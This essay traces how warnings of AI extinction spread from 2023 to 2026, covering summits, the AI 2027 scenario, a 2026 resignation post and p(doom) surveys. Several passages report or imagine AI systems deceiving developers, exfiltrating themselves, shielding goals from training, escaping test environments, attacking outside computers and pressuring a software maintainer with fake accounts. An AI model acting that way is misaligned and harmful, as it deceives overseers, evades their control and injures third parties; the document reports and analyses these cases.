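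A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing and Good had worked. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control", but does not use the word "extinction". The governments promised to share research and meet again, but set no limit on what anyone could build. Sunak's proposal for an expert panel led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

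Techdirt quotes Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, as declaring that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate". Weiss-Blatt predicted a backlash instead, and officials did begin to sound less alarmed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

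### A date and a plot

The 2023 statement contained no story. Two works published in 2025 supplied one each.

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published the scenario *AI 2027* on a website. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month:

1. By early 2026 OpenBrain's own AI is making its research on better algorithms go 50% faster.
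2. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its latest model, and both governments become more afraid of falling behind.
3. In March the company builds a system that beats its best programmers and runs 200,000 copies of it. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI.
4. By September a newer model does AI research better than any person, but it has acquired aims of its own. Staff find signs that it is deceiving them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
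5. In October someone leaks this to the press, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to carry on.

The scenario then has two endings. If the committee carries on, the next model makes itself indispensable, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, fills the world with robots and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If the committee slows down, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

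The story gives a concrete answer to the objection that people would simply switch a dangerous machine off. The committee sees the warning signs, but it also sees a rival a few months behind. Vinge had described the same competitive pressure in 1993, though not in a story with characters and dated events.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, that he had read the scenario and worried about such things. He doubted that America could safely pause AI development if China did not.

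The title *AI 2027* is more precise than the forecast behind it. Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered 2027 plausible, but when the scenario came out, his median estimate for AGI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his estimate to around 2030.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, decline to give a date in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out that September and soon became a New York Times bestseller. They compare the problem to a chess game against a far stronger player, where you can predict who will win but not the moves.

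Their story, which they offer as an illustration rather than a forecast, is about an AI called Sable. Its makers run it overnight on a huge number of chips to work on hard math problems. It thinks in a form they cannot read and has acquired preferences they never intended. Once companies start using it, Sable gets a copy of itself out, raises money and recruits human helpers. It has a laboratory make a virus that leaves survivors prone to cancer, so that a weakened humanity hands over more and more work and computing power in the hope of cures. When Sable no longer needs people, it uses the planet for its own purposes, and they die as a side effect.

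The Sable story retells Bostrom's treacherous turn in a present-day setting, and the need for human labour in the middle of it is an idea that goes back to Butler and Čapek. The plot makes the argument easier to follow but no stronger, since each added event makes the whole story less likely. The book's case depends on the arguments, made in other chapters, that training would produce alien preferences.

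### A petition, videos and a film

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is almost as short as the one-sentence statement, but it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By 2026 the institute counted 134,015 names, more than four times as many as on the pause letter. Anyone could sign online, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

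The statement mentions extinction last in a list of dangers that begins with people losing their economic role and freedom. That helps explain how Bannon and Prince Harry could both support it. It is also stricter than the pause letter, because it sets no end date and would require developers to show that the work is safe.

Online video brought the stories to people who would not read a long scenario or a book. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a half-hour retelling of *AI 2027* that drew several million views on YouTube within months. Many viewers will have left early, but the video probably still reached far more people than had finished the original.

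*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and opened in cinemas across the United States that March. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of several AI companies whether this is a sane time to have a child. Yudkowsky had also connected AI to a child's future in his *TIME* essay three years earlier, when he quoted his partner's email about a little girl losing her first tooth.

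### A critic goes through the links

In November 2025 the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi responded to both works in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that they rest on a sequence Good and Bostrom proposed, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and that nobody has observed any step of it. He also contends that the story distracts from the power of a few large companies.

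He summarises both works loosely. He writes that they say superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but *AI 2027* has an ending in which people keep control, and the book gives no date. His objections to the links still deserve an answer.

**The intelligence explosion.** El Louadi argues that sixty years after Good's paper, no system has improved itself in a sustained way without human direction. He writes that self-improvement experiments produce small gains for one or two rounds and then level off, and that human researchers devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. He adds that progress has followed smooth curves and is getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points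 in 2021 to 3.6.

The two measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as the best models approached that limit. He labels the smooth line as observed progress, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power rather than from results. His formula assumes a smooth relationship, so the line could not have shown a bend if there had been one. The sixty years are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because Good's explosion starts with a machine that designs better than people do, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close.

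Better evidence of acceleration appeared within a year. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the acceleration that El Louadi could not find, and its likely cause is the one Good's argument requires. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

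This is not yet an explosion, because people still direct the work, and a process that has doubled its speed once may double it again or level off. The help is also uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. El Louadi was right in 2025 that nobody had seen self-improvement without human direction, and these findings do not show it either. But his stronger claim, that the record was "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism", is much less convincing now.

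**Strategic awareness.** He also wrote, correctly, that being hard to understand does not make a system an agent. His claim that current models show no sign of pursuing plans of their own no longer holds, at least for short episodes. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its behaviour in training would shape later models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted.

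**Lethal misalignment.** El Louadi considers the flaws of today's models ordinary engineering faults. He points in particular to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as the opposite of the cold pursuit of power that the theory predicts. But sycophancy doesn't favour either explanation, because MIRI's account of training would also predict it at an early stage, when a system rewarded for pleasing people has learned to please them rather than to be right.

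He has better support for his claim that no one has shown a misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct. The Security Institute reported no harm from the July incident, and newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

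## Why did the warning spread so far in September 2026?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 passed 100 million views overnight, and within a week American senators, British politicians and the heads of the largest AI companies were talking about the danger it described. The post contained no new argument or evidence. Researchers, several of them more senior than Coxon, had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings since 2023.

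### What Coxon wrote

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the day after he quit.

Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. In one post, reprinted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

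In a post that TechSpot (2026) quotes, Coxon also explained why people at OpenAI and Anthropic carry on. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but thought they had to get there first because no competitor would act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the developer who blogs as paddo (2026), quotes another post in which Coxon suggested that preventing a catastrophe might take a temporary ban on improving models. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

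Coxon described no particular accident, decision or cover-up and released no documents. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, disagreed, telling Fortune that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

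Krietzberg's remark appears in Forlini's (2026) commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on, which is a little unfair, since he did raise the possibility of a ban. But she was right that he gave regulators no specific conduct to investigate.

Coxon's thread claimed both that many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone and that they are right. Colleagues could confirm the first claim from their own knowledge, but the second depends on the long argument about aims and control, which Coxon mostly left out.

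### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed the first claim within a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, giving a personal estimate of over 10% for the chance of this within the next decade. According to TechSpot, he also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Axios and The Next Web reported the 10% figure without his statement about current models.

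Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He added that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

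Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to paddo. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

These replies are good evidence of what some well-placed people believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because these people work together and have read the same arguments. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, made a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought Coxon could testify to a common, though presumably not universal, view at the two companies, but that other parts of Coxon's message were speculation or outside his expertise.

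The dates changed as people passed the story on. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The summary at the top of paddo's post combines the two and gives Hubinger's estimate as a more than 10% chance of extinction "this decade". In Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026) of Ian Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Coxon says that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the century, about 70 years later than the original date.

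### How far the post travelled

The figures for earlier resignations come from the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, and Mrinank Sharma had worked on safeguards at Anthropic.

| Who resigned | When | What the post said | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
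| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million by 10 September (Forlini); 169 million by 13 September (paddo) |

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views and may not have read the post. Huamani nevertheless reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people" overnight.

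Views also don't measure agreement. By 13 September Coxon's post had 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views, and 164,000 reposts, about one for every 1,000 views. Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views. The counts cover different lengths of time, and a post that spreads beyond its author's usual readers reaches more people who don't care about the subject. But the counts suggest that Coxon's audience was much larger than Sharma's and no keener to repost the message.

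Some people who rejected the warning also brought it new readers. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger and Marks at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, though he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He was angry that people who said they believed the warning kept building AI. Elon Musk called the warning a psychological operation, according to Duncan's essay.

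### Why this warning and not an earlier one?

The message alone cannot explain the difference, because Leike and others had already said much of it. The messenger's rank cannot explain it either, because few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had shared a Turing Award when he left Google and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he left in 2024.

paddo's explanation is that serving staff backed him. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time the head of alignment science agreed in public and gave a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, meaning that people who have kept a view to themselves begin to voice it once they see others doing so.

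That may describe how the replies built up over those two days, but the belief was already public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic were among them. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing.

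Far more insiders backed the letter than backed Coxon, and some of them were very senior, but Lichtenberg counts it among the episodes that had far less effect. Insider agreement was therefore not enough by itself. The form may have mattered more, since the signatories asked for a policy mechanism, whereas Hubinger wrote, with an exclamation mark, that AI could kill all humans.

It is also unclear how much of the audience Hubinger brought. He replied within a day, when Coxon's post was already spreading fast. Axios wrote that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". That is plausible, but we would need hourly counts to see whether views accelerated after his reply, and the published figures are running totals.

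Forlini and her editor thought that recent events had prepared the public for the warning. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments, in some cases attacking other organisations' computers. These incidents gave people concrete examples of machines doing things their makers had not asked for, which Leike's readers in 2024 did not have. But the signatories of the July letter already had some of these examples, so the incidents don't explain why the alarm didn't spread until September.

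Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Americans were already angry about them because of electricity bills and the strain on local resources. Three organisations that track public opinion found that it shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

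A person can object to a data centre without believing that AI will kill anyone. If the two views are linked, it is through distrust. People who already think an industry is harming them may be more willing to listen when one of its employees calls it reckless.

The earlier resignations offer a rough test of whether anger about data centres drove attention. Leike posted when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres, and Sharma posted just as opinion was turning, so Sharma should have reached more people, but he reached about a sixth as many. However, Sharma's letter was poorly suited to spreading a warning about AI. He wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises, which, as Gizmodo noted, he did not name. The comparison therefore weakens the data-centre explanation but does not refute it.

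Publicity also helped the warning spread. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Coxon began a round of interviews the same day. None of this makes his account false, but it gave the post early attention that someone posting a resignation without help would not have had. OpenAI's announcement of the "AGI era" five days earlier also helped, because the subject was already in the news.

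### How an availability cascade works

All of these explanations assume that something about the warning or its moment earned it such a large audience. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process in which a belief can spread widely with no such reason. They called it an availability cascade, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone makes a striking claim about a danger.
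2. People who hear it find the danger easier to call to mind. Since they judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of it, the danger now seems more likely.
3. Some of them repeat the claim. Others repeat it because everyone around them seems to believe it, or because they don't want to look foolish or callous by doubting it.
4. Still more people hear it, often from several directions, and take the repetition as a sign that there must be something in it.
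5. Journalists and politicians respond to the interest, which puts the claim in front of a new audience, and the process starts again from step 2.

A warning can pass through every step in this sequence without anyone checking whether the danger is real. Lichtenberg points out that the size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton. For the same reason, a belief is not shown to be false just because it spread through a cascade.

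A simpler model, the information cascade, shows why a large number of endorsements may be weak evidence. Suppose people announce their views on a claim one after another, and each has a private, independent hunch that is right two times out of three. If the first two people endorse the claim, a third who privately doubts it should still go along with them, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. A thousand endorsements would then reflect the hunches of only two people, and when two such people agree, they are both wrong one time in five.

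Hubinger and Marks had worked on the problem themselves and could report what their colleagues thought, so they were not followers in this sense. Most people who then shared the thread had no such knowledge to add. We therefore learn very little from the millions of views after Hubinger's reply beyond what we learned from the reply itself.

Cascades also depend heavily on chance. Lichtenberg notes that a post may cross a threshold because of when an algorithm picked it up or which accounts shared it first, while an almost identical post does not spread. This could explain a 28-fold gap between Leike and Coxon even if what they said did not differ nearly as much. But this explanation fits nearly any outcome, and nobody can rerun that week to see whether the post would spread as far again.

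Anger about data centres, reports of escaped agents and worry among AI employees were all present in July, when the letter had no comparable effect. These background conditions may have enlarged the potential audience for a warning, but something else must have triggered the spread of this one. The possible triggers are Coxon's blunt wording, the newspaper exclusive, Hubinger's reply and luck. These all occurred within about a day of each other, and their effects cannot be separated using the available figures. Lichtenberg mistakes the background conditions for the trigger when he concludes that "the timing was right".

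### What politicians and companies did next

Politicians reacted within 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the danger "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. According to Duncan's essay, more than 20 members of Congress called for action.

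Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said on X that the people building the technology now admitted it could threaten humanity's future. He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But he had proposed a ban before Coxon resigned, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), so Coxon and Hubinger gave him better evidence for a position he already held. The thread is a more likely cause of what Cruz said, because his party had been resisting regulation, though he committed himself to very little by calling the matter scary.

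Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), noted that it came just days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei named two things that had changed his mind, and the resignation was not one of them. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the way a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet.

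Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

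He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July letter and linked to its website, so the letter's influence on him is easier to see than Coxon's. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, so his position fell well short of the temporary ban that Coxon had raised. He wrote that in 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

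The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it. On 13 September he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down". By the next day the heads of other large companies had joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk among them. Musk had dismissed Coxon's warning only days before.

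The White House moved more slowly and less consistently. In the days before the resignation, Donald Trump had stressed the need to beat China. On 14 September, when the alarm was at its height, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with him, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name sounds more dramatic than it is, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

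By late November, Trump had changed his tone on AI more than his policy. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

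Even that much is hard to credit to Coxon. Trump's first recorded response to the alarm was to reject it. Between then and November, the companies themselves asked for limits, and AI became a central issue in the midterm elections, largely because of jobs and electricity bills. The administration also had a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before Coxon resigned. Any of these could have led to the accord, and voters' dislike of AI gave Trump reason to sound more careful whether or not he had heard of the thread.

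The accord began to have practical consequences in December, when six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord still lets private companies decide for themselves whether to build superintelligence, which Coxon had objected to.

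His former employer, Anthropic, took the step closest to the ban he had raised. On 30 November Amodei announced, in the second part of his essay, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

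## What do the quoted odds of extinction mean?

Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" is what people in AI call a p(doom), or "probability of doom", meaning a person's stated probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. The term began among AI researchers and readers of forums such as LessWrong, and newspapers picked it up in 2023.

A p(doom) is a degree of belief, not a measured rate. An insurer can calculate how often houses burn down from records of many houses, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Someone who says 10% means that AI killing everyone seems to them about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Another person can know the same facts, find the argument less convincing and say 1%, and no calculation will show which of them is wrong.

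### What a usable figure has to state

Two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome, date and conditions. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20% and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. A reporter could quote either as his p(doom). The campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, counts a plague that kills a large part of the population as doom, and warns that many of the people listed gave no date.

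Some quoted odds are conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky is nearly certain that humanity will go extinct if someone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. A person who agreed with him completely, but was confident that governments would ban it first, could still give a p(doom) of 5%.

Four of the five figures below are about extinction, and only two have a deadline. Hinton's comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), and Musk's and Amodei's come from Axios. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post, and Nanda's estimate is in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

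| Who and when | Wording | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction | Extinction | Within three decades |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | Risk "as high as 20%" | Extinction | None |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Wider | None |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | Extinction | 2036 |
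| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, September 2026 | At least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" | Extinction | None |

Amodei's number is the largest, but it also covers the widest range of outcomes. For example, a permanent dictatorship that ruled with the help of AI would be a very bad outcome, but nearly everyone might survive it.

The deadline matters as much as the outcome. If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9. Hinton's upper figure of 20% over thirty years is only about 0.74% a year, or 7% a decade. Hubinger is therefore the more pessimistic of the two, although his figure is lower. The constant rate is only for comparison. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk, so most of his 10% must fall in the later years.

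Deadlines also get lost easily. Shendruk wrote a whole article about Hubinger's number and still gave its date as 2030.

Hinton has given more than one estimate. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, list him at 50%. In a 2024 remark quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he said he personally thought the risk was above 50% but gave a lower figure to allow for colleagues who disagreed. Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton. The two most famous estimates are therefore not independent, and Hinton's lower figure already factors in other people's opinions. In a 2026 BBC interview, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

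Published figures span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy has put the odds at 99.99%. Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### What AI researchers said when asked

Journalists choose whom to quote, so individual estimates can't show what most researchers think. A survey can, but its result depends on how the answers are summarized. Suppose five researchers put the risk of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 17.2%, because the 60% answer pulls it up. Two of the five, or 40%, put the risk at 10% or more. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these three figures as the survey's result.

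The real answers are spread out in much the same way. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the method. In October 2023 the group widened the pool to six publication venues, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both sets of results.

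Everyone who reached the general question had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The group also asked each person at most one of several more direct questions. These covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they were also about more than extinction.

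| What the question asked about | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

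Few people were certain of disaster. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction by all routes combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the 2022 groups were small enough that the gap could have been chance. However, the same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many people. The data are too limited to establish why, but a question that mentions loss of control may simply make extinction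 easier to imagine.

 

Critics say the survey's questions are leading. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they argue that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea, and they point to the survey's links with effective altruism. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions got similar answers. This doesn't answer the objection, because all four questions mention extinction.

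The group has a better answer to the criticism that only worried people replied. Its invitations were vague about the subject, and it looked for response bias but found none large enough to change the results much. Some doubt remains because 85% of those invited did not take part.

### How the result became "half of AI researchers"

In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". Harris then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

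The statistic matches the 2022 question about human inability to control AI, for which the median answer was 10%. Only 162 people answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people, or 2% of the people AI Impacts contacted. The question asked about extinction or similarly bad disempowerment, but the talk mentioned only extinction.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened their 24 March *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with the comparison. They restored the mention of disempowerment but introduced other errors. They wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered, and that half of them gave 10% or more. The 700 were everyone who took any part in the survey, and they qualified by publishing at a conference, whether or not they had any connection to a leading company.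 They also left out the words about control. The median answer to the question without those words was 5%.

Raskin described the plane comparison on NBC's evening news that same month. According to the transcript in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, the presenter, Lester Holt, said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This was closer to the survey than either earlier version, because 48% of the 559 people who answered the general question gave at least 10%.

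In a rebuttal published in May, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin called the claim untrue and directed readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The critics were right about the wording, but the finding held up better than they expected. In 2023, 51% of the 661 people who answered the question about control put the risk at 10% or more. The share was lower on the other direct questions, but still at least 41%.

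The comparison with a plane has weaknesses. Aircraft engineers can base their odds on tests and the records of earlier crashes, but the researchers had no such records, and most of them were not building the most advanced systems. A flight ends within hours, whereas the 2022 question had no deadline. A passenger who doesn't board misses only a trip, while forgoing advanced AI would mean giving up something that most respondents expected to do more good than harm.

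Harris's point holds despite much of this. No airline could sell tickets for a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so the researchers' figure would be unacceptable even if it were divided by ten. In September 2026, Axios made a closer comparison, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. It is closer because Hubinger works for a company that builds AI. But Axios also noted that people in AI laboratories can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is not what an engineer would mean by it.

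### Newer surveys

No later survey has repeated the extinction questions with a comparable sample of researchers. A University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand, as RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

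That result contradicts AI Impacts less than the headline suggests. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. But the result suggests that few researchers think first of extinction unless someone asks about it.

Knowledge of the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had heard of few of the basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for MIRI's argument about why AI would seek power. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extinction. Neither survey can show whether studying the arguments makes people worry or people who are already worried tend to study them.

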